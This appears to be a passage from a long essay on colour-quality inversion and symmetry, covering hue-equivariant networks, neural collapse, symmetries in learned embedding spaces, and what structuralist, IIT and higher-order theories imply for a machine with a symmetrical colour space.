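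In a more recent test, *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed hues rather than channel order in computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. ResNet44, a standard image network, made no errors when the test images had the same range of hues as the training images. When the researchers shifted the hues throughout the test images out of that range, it got 51.25 per cent wrong.

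The result is different if the channels are in the unusual order from the start. *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (2018) found that reordering the channels in both the training and the test images made no significant difference. Training on images with two channels swapped, from starting weights *W*₀, goes through the same steps as training on ordinary images from *W*₀*P*, except that two columns of weights are swapped throughout. Both starting points are equally likely because engineers normally choose the starting weights at random, without favouring any channel.

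A network trained this way resembles Len, who has had his unusual corneas all his life. But Len inherits a brain organised like everyone else's, so red things put his brain into the "green" state. The network inherits no such organisation, and what it learns about tomatoes depends on the images rather than on the order of the channels. The same difference mattered for exchanged cone pigments, where it was unclear whether the developing brain would connect the cones according to their type or their responses.

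### Networks that ignore or track hue

Engineers can make a network less sensitive to hue by converting every image to grey or by randomly changing the hues of the training images. They can also build an *invariant* network, whose output stays the same when the hue changes. If *h* is a shift in hue, *f* is the network and *x* is an image, then *f*(*hx*) = *f*(*x*). But invariance discards information about colour, which can help distinguish similar things.

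An *equivariant* network keeps that information. Its features change with the hue, but in a predictable way:

*f*(*hx*) = *hf*(*x*)

On the right-hand side, *h* rearranges the features rather than the colours of the image. One way to achieve this is to make several copies of the image with the hue turned by equal steps, apply the same filters to each copy and stack the results in order. Turning the hue of the original image by one step moves every result one place along the stack, with the last moving to the front. Averaging over the stack would make the output invariant.

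None of the hue-equivariant networks had an error rate above 0.6 per cent on the test in which ResNet44 got about half its answers wrong. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) also reports greater robustness to shifts in hue on every dataset tested. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) shows that a hue-equivariant network still keeps colour information, because its features, unlike ResNet44's, could be used to sort pictures of cars by colour.

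Saturation and lightness are harder to handle than hue because their scales have ends. Rotating the hue circle by any angle gives the same circle, but increasing every saturation by the same amount pushes the most vivid colours off the end of the scale. Yang and colleagues solve this by treating the scale as the projection of a circle onto a line, so that every value between the two ends corresponds to two points on the circle. The network can then use rotations where the original scale allows only a reflection. In their test of shifts in saturation, the average equivariance error was less than 0.00001, compared with 0.445 for an earlier method that cut off values at the ends.

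A hue-equivariant layer also has the kind of symmetry that the permuted-weight twin did not need. Rearranging a list of features does not change the distance between two such lists, so

|*f*(*hx*) − *f*(*hy*)| = |*hf*(*x*) − *hf*(*y*)| = |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)|.

Shifting all the hues by one of the network's steps therefore preserves every distance among the features. Block asked for possible creatures whose colour space lacks our irregularities, and engineers can build a layer that lacks them for hue. However, a later layer that used hue to recognise oranges would break the symmetry again.

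### Six ways to permute three channels

The permuted-weight twin differs physically from the original, though only in its first layer. But Chalmers and others imagine an inverted twin who is physically identical to the original person. Group theory helps work out what such a twin could do with her colours in imagination.

Suppose, unrealistically, that every colour quality consists of three interchangeable channels. There are six ways to permute them:

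| Permutation | Red becomes | Green becomes | Blue becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | red | green | blue |
| Red–green swap | green | red | blue |
| Red–blue swap | blue | green | red |
| Green–blue swap | red | blue | green |
| Forward rotation | green | blue | red |
| Backward rotation | blue | red | green |

Applying them in a different order can change the result. Applying the red–blue swap and then the forward rotation leaves red where it was and exchanges green with blue, whereas applying the rotation first leaves blue where it was and exchanges red with green.

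Let *p* be the red–blue swap that relates the twin's qualities to the original's. If the original's visual field is *x*, the twin's is *px*. Now suppose that both perform the same mental operation *f*, such as imagining the scene in grey. They have identical brains, so their experiences should still be related by the same swap afterwards:

*f*(*px*) = *pf*(*x*)

The operation must commute with the swap, just as a hue-equivariant network commutes with a shift in hue. Imagining the scene in grey passes this test, and so does greying only its right half. Finding the strongest channel in the top-left corner and swapping the other two throughout the scene also passes, because the scene determines which channels to swap.

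The forward rotation fails because it does not preserve the red–blue swap between the two experiences. It turns the original's red patch green but the twin's corresponding blue patch red. If the swap still held, the twin's patch would also be green.

Suppose someone nevertheless asks them both to imagine red things turning green, green things turning blue and blue things turning red. The twin learned "red" from blood, "green" from grass and "blue" from the sea, so she follows the instruction like this:

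| Instruction | What the original does | What the twin does |
|---|---|---|
| Turn red to green | red → green | blue → green |
| Turn green to blue | green → blue | green → red |
| Turn blue to red | blue → red | red → blue |

If ρ is the forward rotation, the twin has performed *p*ρ*p* = ρ⁻¹, the backward rotation. Both people will say they followed the instruction and will describe the imagined scene in the same words.

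The twin could discover that she had turned her colours the other way if she could also perform the forward rotation on the qualities themselves, without relying on what she had learned to call "red". She would find that this gave a different result from following the instruction, while the original would find that the results matched. They would then say different things, which is impossible if their brains are identical, so they cannot both have this ability.

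They can still rotate their colours by using samples, such as remembered blood, grass and sea. The operation takes these samples as inputs, and the twin's samples are swapped too. This also explains how both can call a tomato "red", just as exchanging both the incoming and the stored codes left the earlier network's output unchanged. Without a sample, an operation that commutes with all six permutations could not turn a grey wall red. All six leave grey unchanged, so they would have to leave the resulting colour unchanged too.

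A believer in intrinsic qualities can accept this analysis as a description of how inverted twins would behave alike. But it does not show that such twins are possible, and it assumes a symmetry that human colour lacks, since vivid red is lighter than vivid blue. If the twin has human qualities with red and blue swapped, a vivid red tomato gives her a darker quality than a vivid blue flower does, but she says the tomato looks lighter because her brain is identical to the original's. She would be wrong about her own experience, a consequence Sundström finds unacceptable.

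## Symmetries in learned embedding spaces

Engineers design hue-equivariant layers to be symmetrical, but training can also produce symmetries that nobody designed. A trained network represents each input by a list of numbers called an embedding, which one can treat as a point in a space. If such a network had sensory qualities, a structuralist would probably look for their relations in the distances between these points. Two qualities could then change places only if an automorphism of the space of embeddings exchanged their corresponding points.

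### Rotating the points and exchanging the items

Suppose a network places red things at (1, 0), yellow things at (0, 1), green things at (−1, 0) and blue things at (0, −1). A linear readout turns each embedding into a word. It stores a weight vector for each word, multiplies each weight by the matching number in the embedding, adds up the products and outputs the word with the highest total. If each word's weights equal the embedding of its colour, a red tomato scores 1 for "red", 0 for "yellow" and "blue", and −1 for "green".

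If the engineer rotates every embedding by 30 degrees, the tomato moves to about (0.87, 0.5). With the old weights, it then scores 0.87 for "red" and 0.5 for "yellow". Rotating the weights as well restores all the original scores, just as permuting the weights cancelled the swap of colour channels.

The distances between embeddings also stay the same. The rotation changes only the coordinates, just as turning a map on a table leaves the towns on it the same distances apart.

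Here too, the cancellation doesn't depend on symmetry. If red were at (2, 0) and yellow at (0, 3), the six distances between the four colours would all differ, so no two colours could swap places without changing those distances. The engineer could still rotate the colours by any angle and correct the readout.

An automorphism maps items to items while preserving every distance. In the square, one such mapping moves tomatoes to (−1, 0) and grass to (1, 0), and leaves lemons and the sky where they are. Tomatoes then have the relational place that grass had. In the irregular arrangement, the same exchange is not an automorphism because it would change the distance between tomatoes and lemons from 3.6 to 3.2.

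With a corrected readout, a quarter turn of the square is only a change of coordinates, though it can look like both operations at once because it gives tomatoes the coordinates that lemons had. The turned square coincides with the original, which shows that red and yellow have the same pattern of distances to the other colours. The inversion problem comes from this shared pattern and exists whether or not anyone turns the square.

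Training often does not determine the coordinates of an embedding space. In *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026) study a simplified model in which training can move the embeddings just before the readout to any position. They prove that rotating the target vectors representing the labels rotates the optimal readout weights but leaves the optimal embeddings unchanged.

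In practice, the axes are not always arbitrary. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (Santamaria, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined autoencoders, which compress images and then reconstruct them. When the compressed form had only three channels, one controlled brightness and the other two controlled opponent colours. This happened even in a plain autoencoder, whose training objective favours no orientation. Rotating its embeddings would mix these axes but would not change the distances between them.

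### Ten classes at equal distances

An extreme symmetry can appear when engineers keep training an image classifier after it has stopped making errors on its training images. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) did this in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, using three types of network and seven standard image collections with the same number of examples in each class. In the last layer before the readout, the embeddings of each class converged on their average, and the class averages moved towards equal distances from one another. Papyan and colleagues named these changes neural collapse.

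The class averages approach the same distance from the overall average, and the cosine of the angle between any two of *K* classes, measured from that overall average, approaches −1/(*K* − 1). In the limit, every pair of class averages is equally far apart, so cats are as far from dogs as from lorries. Four classes form a tetrahedron, since four points in a plane cannot all be equally far apart. Ten classes need nine dimensions, with angles of about 96 degrees.

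Every rearrangement of the classes preserves these distances, so *K* classes have *K*! automorphisms, or 3,628,800 for ten classes. Using information from outside the space to fix one class leaves 362,880. Fixing eight leaves two that can still be swapped, so removing the symmetry requires fixing nine. For the square, fixing two neighbouring corners is enough.

The classifier still distinguishes all ten classes. This counts against Rosenthal's claim that a creature with a symmetrical space could not distinguish stimuli on opposite sides of the axis, if a classifier's discriminations can be fairly compared with a creature's.

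It is less clear how often networks reach this state. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports the effect on training images but not on test images. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* states that measurements of networks' feature layers and of a late visual area of the brain do not support the collapse hypothesis. Complete collapse is best treated as a limit that some classifiers approach on their training data.

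### Months, chords and clock arithmetic

Language models represent the months roughly as a circle in calendar order, and weekdays and hue names in similar loops. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues trace these shapes to the models' training text in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026). Adjusted for how common each month's name is, the rate at which two months appear near each other depends mainly on the interval between them, so January and February appear together about as often as November and December.

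If only the interval matters, moving every month forward by one leaves the whole table of co-occurrences unchanged. Karkada and colleagues prove that a simple word-embedding model trained on such a table represents month *t* by waves:

cos(2π*t*/12), sin(2π*t*/12), cos(4π*t*/12), sin(4π*t*/12), …

Each wave's amplitude depends on how quickly co-occurrence falls as the interval between months grows. The first two coordinates form the circle, and the later ones add ripples. Twelve equally spaced points have 24 automorphisms, 12 rotations and 12 reflections. That January is opposite July can be worked out from the distances, but not which point is January.

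In real text the symmetry is approximate. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) counted how often pairs of months co-occurred in 17 million words of Wikipedia, after separating the month "May" from the verb "may". The average counts for months the same interval apart accounted for 87 per cent of the variation between pairs.

Storan and colleagues also studied the major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Shifting every chord up or down by the same amount roughly preserves which chords occur near one another, and this symmetry accounts for 83.0 per cent of the variation. Adding a symmetry that exchanges major chords with minor ones lowers the figure only to 82.2 per cent. The pattern of which chords occur near one another therefore barely distinguishes major from minor, although the two sound quite different to most listeners.

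Seasonal words such as "ski", which goes with December rather than August, help place the months in a circle. When Karkada and colleagues removed all the co-occurrences between months, the circle survived because seasonal words still connected each month to a time of year. These words don't break the symmetry of the months in their mathematical model, because the model spreads them evenly around the year. Moving all the months and seasonal words forward together therefore preserves every relation. This resembles exchanging warm with cool at the same time as red with green. Real vocabularies are less even, and a cluster of words about Christmas could be enough to identify December.

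Training on arithmetic can also produce a circle. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, study networks that learn addition modulo 97, where totals start again from 0 after 96, so 90 + 10 = 3. The embeddings and the readout weights both form circles in two dimensions, whereas neural collapse would put the 97 possible answers at equal distances from one another in 96 dimensions.

Tan and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Equal distances reduce the prediction error by an amount that stays bounded as the number of possible answers, *K*, grows. When large weights are penalised, the circle's advantage grows in proportion to *K*, so even a small penalty can favour the circle when there are many answers. The readout weights settle into a plane first, and the training signal then moves the embeddings only within that plane.

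The circle of 97 numbers has 194 automorphisms if distance is its only relation. One of them adds 5 to every number, but it does not preserve addition, because the sum of two shifted numbers is 10 more than their original sum, which has itself shifted by only 5. If addition also counts as a relation, the only automorphism left, apart from the identity, swaps each number with its negative, such as 1 with 96. Zero is then identifiable, but the relations do not distinguish 1 from 96, just as algebraic relations over the real numbers do not distinguish *i* from −*i*.

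A symmetry of the task need not be a symmetry of any one network's embeddings. For example, multiplying every number by 5 preserves addition but not distance. One network might therefore put 1 next to 0 on its circle while another puts 5 there, and both could add correctly. Tan and colleagues undo this kind of relabelling before plotting the circle in numerical order.

### What breaks a symmetry

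*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists equally large classes and noise-free labels among the conditions for neural collapse, and few natural datasets meet them. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* that when classes differ in size, the lengths of the class vectors and the angles between them depend on how many examples each class has. If five classes have 5,000 images each and five have 500, a large class can no longer change places with a small one, but classes of equal size remain interchangeable in the idealised theory. That leaves 5! × 5!, or 14,400, of the original 3,628,800 automorphisms.

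If the imbalance is large enough, the readout vectors of the small classes merge into one. Li and colleagues prove that a simple correction restores the full symmetry even when the data are uneven. The correction averages the error within each class and then across classes, instead of over all the images, so that small classes count as much as large ones.

Text is also uneven because the same words can continue in several ways. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that embeddings learned from such text reflect how concepts are organised, which they could not do if they were all equally far apart.

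Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small language models to predict eight labels, such as RED_CIRCLE, that combined two colours with four shapes. The training targets treated RED_CIRCLE as no closer to RED_SQUARE than to BLUE_STAR. Early in training, inputs that shared a colour or a shape still had similar embeddings in the last layer. With more training, the embeddings for different labels moved towards being equally far apart, especially in the larger models.

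In its ideal form, the early arrangement has 48 automorphisms, because the two colours can be swapped and the four shapes can be reordered in 24 ways. In the final arrangement, all eight labels are equally far apart, so every reordering of them is an automorphism, giving 8!, or 40,320. Fixing three labels is enough to determine the rest in the early arrangement, but the final one needs seven. Zhao and colleagues found that earlier layers can keep the similarities of colour and shape after the last layer has largely lost them. If those layers count as part of the structure, most of the extra symmetry disappears, although a symmetry can still map any of the eight labels to any other.

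Vision networks show a similar loss. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, compared eleven of them with a model of human colour naming based on a large survey. In all eleven, the early layers reflected the gradual overlap between people's colour categories. Most lost some of this agreement towards the output, but two trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images kept it. Human colour categories also differ in size. Green covers much more of colour space than yellow, so a network that reproduces the categories faithfully cannot treat those two hues as interchangeable.

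The readout assigns a different word to each class, but in neural collapse its weights preserve the symmetry because they form the same equidistant arrangement as the class averages. Swapping the averages for cats and dogs, along with their readout weights, leaves every relation between averages and weights unchanged. The classes differ in that one output is connected to the word "cat" and the other to "dog". Like paint on the corners of the square, these labels come from outside the space.

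### Rotated colour worlds

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) found that models trained only on text arrange colour words partly as the colours are arranged in human colour space, and that the match is better for warm colours than for cool ones. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a model could use such relations when the colours had unfamiliar coordinates.

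Patel and Pavlick worked with 367 colour names and their RGB codes. A prompt paired some names with codes, for example the main colours and various shades of red, and the model then had to name other codes, such as shades of blue. In the rotated versions, they turned the whole set of colours by 90, 180 or 270 degrees around an axis of RGB space, which gave each name a new code but kept the distances between colours the same. In a random version, they shuffled the names. The table gives the results for GPT-3, the largest model they tested.

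| Version | First answer correct | Correct answer among the first three |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 34% |
| Rotated | 21% | 36% |
| Random | 11% | 13% |

The scoring was lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red", but it was equally lenient in all three versions. GPT-3 did about as well with rotated codes as with real ones. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a look-up table of memorised codes could hardly explain this. The much smaller GPT-2 models did poorly in all three versions.

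The experiment is good evidence that GPT-3 used relations between colours, but it does not show that any colours are interchangeable. Rotating the colour codes changes their coordinates, but the examples in the prompt show the model where some of the colours have moved, so it can adjust its naming to match. A test for interchangeable colours would have to withhold those examples and ask the model to assign the names from the distances alone.

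### Translation without paired examples

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, described vec2vec, a method that learns to translate one text model's embeddings into another's without paired examples. It trains on a million texts embedded by the first model and a million different texts embedded by the second. Training pushes the translated embeddings to be indistinguishable, as a group, from the second model's own. It also requires that translating there and back returns the original embedding, and that translation preserves the similarities between texts.

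Jha and colleagues tested the method on batches of 8,192 new texts, in 20 combinations of source and target model. The translated embedding was closest to the correct one for 82 to 100 per cent of the texts. Without translation, almost no texts were matched correctly in 14 of the 20 combinations, because the two models' coordinates were unrelated. The other six combinations paired models built on the same earlier network, BERT, and these models' coordinates were already similar enough to match. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) aligns embedding spaces using only linear transformations, which include rotations.

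This high accuracy is indirect evidence that these spaces have few near-symmetries that move a large share of the texts. Suppose that some exchange of texts preserved all the similarities in the first space and left its overall distribution unchanged. Making that exchange and then applying the correct translation would meet all three training requirements as well as the correct translation alone does, so training could easily settle on the wrong pairing.

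The evidence is weaker for symmetries that affect only a few texts. Exchanging everything about January with everything about July, for instance, might hardly change the average accuracy. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several training runs because the method is unstable, and some of the discarded runs may have ended in a wrong pairing. On medical records, accuracy ranged from 100 per cent for some pairs of models to 1 per cent for another. The translators had trained on search questions and Wikipedia answers, so unfamiliar material is a more likely explanation for the low accuracy than symmetry.

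Jha and colleagues also tried standard matching methods, including the Gromov–Wasserstein method that Kawakita and colleagues used for human colour ratings. These failed on the same 14 combinations, even when given both models' embeddings of the same texts. Since vec2vec found the correct pairings, I would not attribute the failure to symmetry. The search may have settled on a poor solution, or small differences between the models may have given a wrong pairing a better score than the correct one.

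### Aligning a space with itself

A more direct test gives the matching algorithm two copies of the same table of distances. Pairing every colour with itself always fits perfectly, so the test has to exclude that solution. One way is to forbid pairing red with red, find the best remaining pairing of all the colours, and repeat this for every other colour. If the best alternative for red fits almost perfectly, the colour it pairs with red is one that red could change places with. When colours are closely spaced, one must also forbid pairing a colour with its near neighbours, because exchanging two barely different reds changes the distances very little.

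Whether an exchange of colours fits well enough depends on how much the distances between colours vary by chance. One can estimate this variation by retraining the network from different random starting weights and recording the largest difference between the two networks in the distance between any two colours. An exchange whose error is smaller than this is a near-automorphism that the measurements cannot rule out.

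Suppose training has produced the four-colour square, but with red at (1.1, 0) instead of (1, 0). There are 23 pairings besides the identity:

| Exchange | Largest change in any distance |
|---|---|
| Yellow ↔ blue | 0 |
| Red ↔ green | 0.07 |
| Half turn | 0.07 |
| Quarter turn, either way | 0.10 |
| Red ↔ yellow, green ↔ blue | 0.10 |
| Red ↔ blue, green ↔ yellow | 0.10 |
| Any of the other 16 | At least 0.61 |

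If distances vary by 0.05 between training runs, only the exchange of yellow and blue passes as a symmetry. If they vary by 0.15, all seven non-trivial symmetries of the square pass, and the displacement of red is too small to identify red.

Storan and colleagues' averaging method, which they used for the months of the year, is simpler when a particular symmetry is already suspected. It replaces each distance with the average over all the pairs that the symmetry would make equal, then measures how much of the original variation remains. Shuffling the labels shows how much agreement to expect by chance. In their study, the predicted month embeddings matched the real ones with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 after shuffling.

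In a fully collapsed ten-class classifier, any class average can be exchanged with any other without changing the relations among them. Using only these relations to match the averages with those of a second collapsed network would therefore pair just one class in ten correctly on average. An earlier layer of the same classifier might still place cats nearer to dogs than to lorries and allow far fewer exchanges. Whether the network's space is symmetrical depends on which layers are counted as part of it, and on whether the labels are counted too.

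## Whether a symmetrical machine space would leave its qualities indeterminate

Suppose that a machine has sensory qualities, that the relations among these qualities fix what they are, and that its colour space after training is the four-colour square. The colours of tomatoes, lemons, grass and the sky are at the corners, and for any two corners, at least one of the square's eight automorphisms maps the first to the second.

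The last two suppositions contradict each other on one definition of structuralism. Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, defines structuralism as the assumption that every quality has a location in the structure that no other quality shares. Structuralism is then true of a space only if the identity is its sole automorphism, so the machine would be a counterexample. Kleiner adds that most spaces in mathematics and the natural sciences have other automorphisms, and that scientists can use such spaces to describe experience without being structuralists. Keeping both suppositions requires a weaker definition. Perhaps relations determine how many qualities there are and how they differ, even though several qualities share the same relational description.

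### What the relations settle

On this weaker reading, the relations determine how many qualities the machine has. The four qualities are weakly discernible, so we would count one instead of four only if we merged the positions in an orbit.

The relations also determine whether any of the machine's four qualities exactly matches a human one, at least if a quality depends on its place in the whole space. The square is symmetrical, so its qualities can be rearranged without changing the relations between them. Human colour space probably has no such symmetry. If so, the two spaces differ in structure, and no machine quality has all the relations of human red.

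An approximate match is harder to settle. For any pairing of the machine's four colours with Nonvert's four hues, rotating or reflecting the square before pairing gives another pairing with the same error. The 24 pairings therefore form three sets of eight, and the pairings within a set fit equally well.

The relations leave open which quality the machine has now. Suppose its camera shows a tomato, then a lemon, then grass. The relations determine that the grass quality is opposite the tomato quality and next to the lemon quality. But the same would be true if the sequence had started at any corner of the square and gone either way round, which gives eight possible sequences, one for each automorphism. Once the first two qualities are fixed, no further choice arises, because every later quality has a unique description in terms of those two.

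People could say five things about this choice:

| What fixes the present quality | The tomato quality | Match with a human quality |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the orbit | Has only its relations to the machine's other qualities | None exactly |
| Bare distinctness | One of four, but no relation identifies it | None exactly |
| Inputs, outputs and history | The one tied to tomatoes | Possible, if shared stimuli are enough |
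| An intrinsic quality | One of four, whatever its relations | Possible, but structure cannot reveal it |
| Internal causal structure | The one with a particular causal structure | Only if the causal structures match |

### Accepting the orbit

Liu's comparison with spacetime physics gave one reason to deny any fact beyond the orbit. The LessWrong essay *inverting qualia with group theory* suggests another. If exchanging red and green is a symmetry of everything a system does, each operation *f* must commute with the exchange *g*, so that *f*(*gx*) = *gf*(*x*). The inverted twins had to meet the same condition.

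If *f* produces a word, the exchange *g* leaves that word alone, because *g* moves only colours. So *gf*(*x*) is *f*(*x*), and the system must produce the same word for red as for green. It could never report which it had. If the difference between them affects nothing the system can do, it looks dispensable.

However, the machine calls tomatoes "red" and grass "green", so its processing must break the symmetry somewhere between the square and the output. Someone who denies any further fact can reply that words lie outside the quality space, but then they can no longer support the denial by appealing to what the system can do.

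Others will accept that the four qualities are distinct and deny only that relations can single one out. This gives the right number of qualities, and mathematicians already accept something similar about *i* and −*i*, which are distinct even though their algebraic relations to the real numbers are the same. But an engineer can easily single out the machine's present quality as the one it has when a certain unit is most active. So the limitation applies only to descriptions restricted to relations within the quality space. Anyone who takes this position needs to explain why facts about the machine's units or surroundings only help us identify a quality and do not help make it the quality it is.

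### Looking outside the quality space

Marlo Paßler and Adrien Doerig argue in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* that even the kind of quality depends on the processing around the space. They compare two flat spaces of brain activity, each with two opponent dimensions, which are red–green and blue–yellow in one space and pleasant–unpleasant and calm–excited in the other. The spaces could have the same shape, and with suitable connections, the neurons involved could swap functions. They conclude that the connections to earlier and later processing determine what each dimension stands for.

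If connections can distinguish colour from emotion, they may also distinguish red from green. Rosenthal ties qualities to stimuli, so on his account the tomato quality is the one that lets the machine pick out red things. He sees this as an advantage because experimenters control the stimuli and can therefore test a claim about a quality without relying on introspection.

Learning history is less helpful. Suppose engineers copy a trained network's weights into a new machine that has never received an image. Both machines will respond to their next tomato in the same way. If history fixes the quality, the new machine's tomato quality may be undetermined, even though the machine now works exactly as the original does. If history doesn't matter, current connections must fix the quality, and these may have symmetries of their own. For example, a robot might sort red blocks into a left-hand bin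 and green blocks into a right-hand bin in a perfectly mirror-symmetrical room. Swapping red with green and left with right would then preserve every relation. Real rooms are rarely so regular, so this is a problem more in principle than in practice.

### Intrinsic qualities and causal structure

A believer in intrinsic qualities thinks the tomato quality was already like something before the machine saw anything else. Kleiner shows that this view is compatible with mathematics. Even a set of qualities with no relations counts as a mathematical structure, and every rearrangement of it is an automorphism. Qualities in a rigid space could have intrinsic natures as well as unique locations, so Kleiner goes too far in saying that the existence of intrinsic or private properties "simply means" that a structure has automorphisms besides the identity. On the intrinsic view, a symmetrical machine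 is therefore no more mysterious than an asymmetrical one, but no study of either machine's weights, activations or behaviour would reveal which intrinsic qualities it had.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory (IIT). Its proponents start with features they think every experience has, such as being unified and specific, and translate each into a requirement on physical causes and effects. For a system of units in a given state, they then work out a "Φ-structure" of causal distinctions and the relations that bind them. They hold that the shape of the Φ-structure is the quality of the whole experience, and that parts of the structure correspond to particular contents.

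Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, contrast this with research based on similarity ratings, which describes each colour by comparing it with others. They argue that relations alone may be too easy to satisfy, which is Newman's objection again, and that IIT can supply a basis for the relations. On their account, red would be closer to orange than to blue because of the internal structure of each colour.

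This is still mostly a research programme. Redness seems to have no parts that introspection can separate, and Hendren and colleagues describe the causal structure proposed for it, a "color kernel", as a placeholder. They suggest starting from measured similarities between colours and looking for causal structures that reproduce them. If the set of similarities were symmetrical, two of these structures could be swapped and still fit it, and researchers would have to look at the stimuli to tell which structure belonged to red.

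IIT would also have a surprising implication if the machine's hardware were symmetrical, so that exchanging the red-selective units with the green-selective ones preserved every causal connection. The Φ-structure for red alone would then have the same shape as the one for green alone, so red and green would apparently feel the same when they occurred separately. Symmetrical embeddings do not require symmetrical hardware, since the same calculation can run on differently organised chips. But IIT does not imply that every symmetrical machine has four qualities.

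Paßler and Doerig raise a different objection, that one can change a brain's causal structure without changing its present behaviour, by adding a loop that affects nothing downstream or by inhibiting cells that are already silent. An engineer could add such a loop to the machine's red-selective units alone. On IIT, this might break the symmetry and change the quality the machine experiences when it sees a tomato, but no report would reflect the change. IIT's proponents can accept that because they do not define experience by reports, but they then lose the usual way to check what a colour looks like to someone.

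### Symmetry as the mark of a sense

Symmetry may also carry information about qualities. AI-PHI's *Qualia and Symmetry* summarises a 2025 talk in which the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai proposed that each sense corresponds to its own symmetry group. For example, moving a cup across a picture leaves it a cup, and raising a tune by a few notes leaves it the same tune. A vision network might be equivariant to movements across the image, and a hearing network to shifts in pitch. These groups would then help to explain why seeing differs from hearing, without reference to anyone's labels for the networks.

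Kanai's group had already trained a "meta-network" on the internal structure of other networks, and it distinguished networks trained on vision from networks trained on hearing. This is evidence that training on different senses produces different internal structures, but the structures that differ need not be symmetries.

Kanai proposes that particular colours and pitches emerge when biology or experience partly breaks the symmetry. If training on many tomatoes distinguished red from the other corners of the colour square, only yellow and blue could still change places without altering the relations between the colours. A perfectly symmetrical machine would presumably have the general quality of colour but no particular colours, which is difficult to reconcile with its ability to tell four colours apart.

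*Principal bundle geometry of qualia* gives symmetrical positions a more definite role in a three-level scheme. The symmetry group defines the sense, what stays the same under the symmetries identifies the thing perceived, such as a cat, and the position on an orbit (a set of positions related by the symmetries) gives a changeable attribute, such as the cat's location. The group fixes the distances along an orbit, whereas learning can alter the relations between cats and other things. This explains how one location differs from another, but not which location the cat has if nothing else is in view.

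The symmetry group alone does not determine which sense it belongs to either. A line of nine greys and a line of nine loudnesses have the same two automorphisms. A perfect circle of hues has the same symmetries as the circle of musical pitches formed by treating notes an octave apart as the same. Kanai could include how each group acts on whole scenes and sounds, but the account would then need more than the spaces of colours and pitches.

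### Thoughts that describe by comparison

Symmetry is a particular problem for Rosenthal's theory that a conscious perception requires a thought about its mental quality. In this theory, what the perception is like depends on how this higher-order thought describes the quality. According to Fleming and Shea's *Quality space computations for consciousness*, the thought represents the quality by the quality's location in a quality space.

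Suppose the machine has such thoughts and can describe a quality only by comparing it with others. It thinks of the tomato quality as lying one side-length from two other qualities and a diagonal from a third. This describes the other three qualities equally well. Tomatoes, lemons, grass and the sky would therefore all be the same to the machine consciously, although it would still sort them without error. If it saw a tomato on the left and grass on the right, it could be aware of two opposite qualities but not of which was on which side.

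Rosenthal can avoid this by denying that quality spaces have symmetries, or by letting the thought refer to a stimulus. He already describes the conscious appearance of red as what it is like to see something red. But the machine must then have a way to think of red things that does not rely on comparing colours. It might think of them as the things shaped like tomatoes.

Another option is a higher-order state that changes with the colour. In Hakwan Lau's version of higher-order theory, a monitoring mechanism assigns an index to each sensory state, and similarities between the indices determine what the experience is like. If the indices for the machine's four colours also formed a square, their relations would not identify red any better than the original relations did. If they formed an irregular shape, the machine's conscious colours would be asymmetrical even though its sensory layer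 was symmetrical.

### How much of the space affects one experience

Fleming and Shea distinguish two ways a quality space might be involved in experience. On the "instantiated relations" view, people experience only relations between qualities that are present, much as a thermometer reading shows the mercury's current level but not the other levels it could reach. On the "whole-structure" view, the entire space affects what each quality is like, much as a dot on a phone's map shows where you are in relation to everything else on the map.

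How a symmetrical space threatens structural individuation depends on which relations count. If only present relations count, a machine that sees nothing but red experiences no differences between colours, and even a perfectly rigid space would not supply any. Fleming and Shea say that this view leaves the impression that there is an intrinsic colour in addition to its relations. Structural individuation therefore fits better with the whole-structure view, on which the unoccupied positions help to fix red, although in the square they help to fix green in exactly the same way.

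Fleming and Shea ask which theories of consciousness could support a quality space. *Localist* theories place the basis of experience in sensory areas, where an activity pattern's location among other possible patterns can give the experience its character. *Lean* theories add a process that makes sensory content conscious without copying it. Localist and lean theories are both compatible with either view. *Full-content* theories, including Rosenthal's, require another state to describe or copy the sensory content. They have difficulty with the whole-structure view because the system would have to represent its entire quality space again. Paßler and Doerig object that copying a pattern does not copy what its dimensions mean, because their meaning depends on how the rest of the system uses the pattern.

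Experiments might distinguish the two views. Fleming and Shea suggest altering the structure of a brain's activation space and then recreating the original local pattern, perhaps by activating selected neurons with light. On the whole-structure view, the experience should differ. They also cite an experiment in which strengthening the connections between two points of visual space altered the perceived distance between untrained locations. That result fits the whole-structure view, but the training may simply have changed the activity patterns.

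The intervention would be easy in an artificial network but much less informative. In a network where information flows only forwards, recreating a layer's activations and leaving later layers alone must give the same output, so the machine could not report any change in the quality.

Current tests for machine consciousness may provide evidence about whether a system is conscious, but they do not establish which colour it experiences. A 2023 checklist by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues includes "sparse and smooth coding" that generates a quality space. Smooth coding gives similar stimuli similar representations, so a perfectly circular hue space could meet this criterion. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) links higher-order theory to metacognitive access, which it measures partly by how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.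 Swapping two symmetrical qualities would leave that score unchanged.

### Which layer counts

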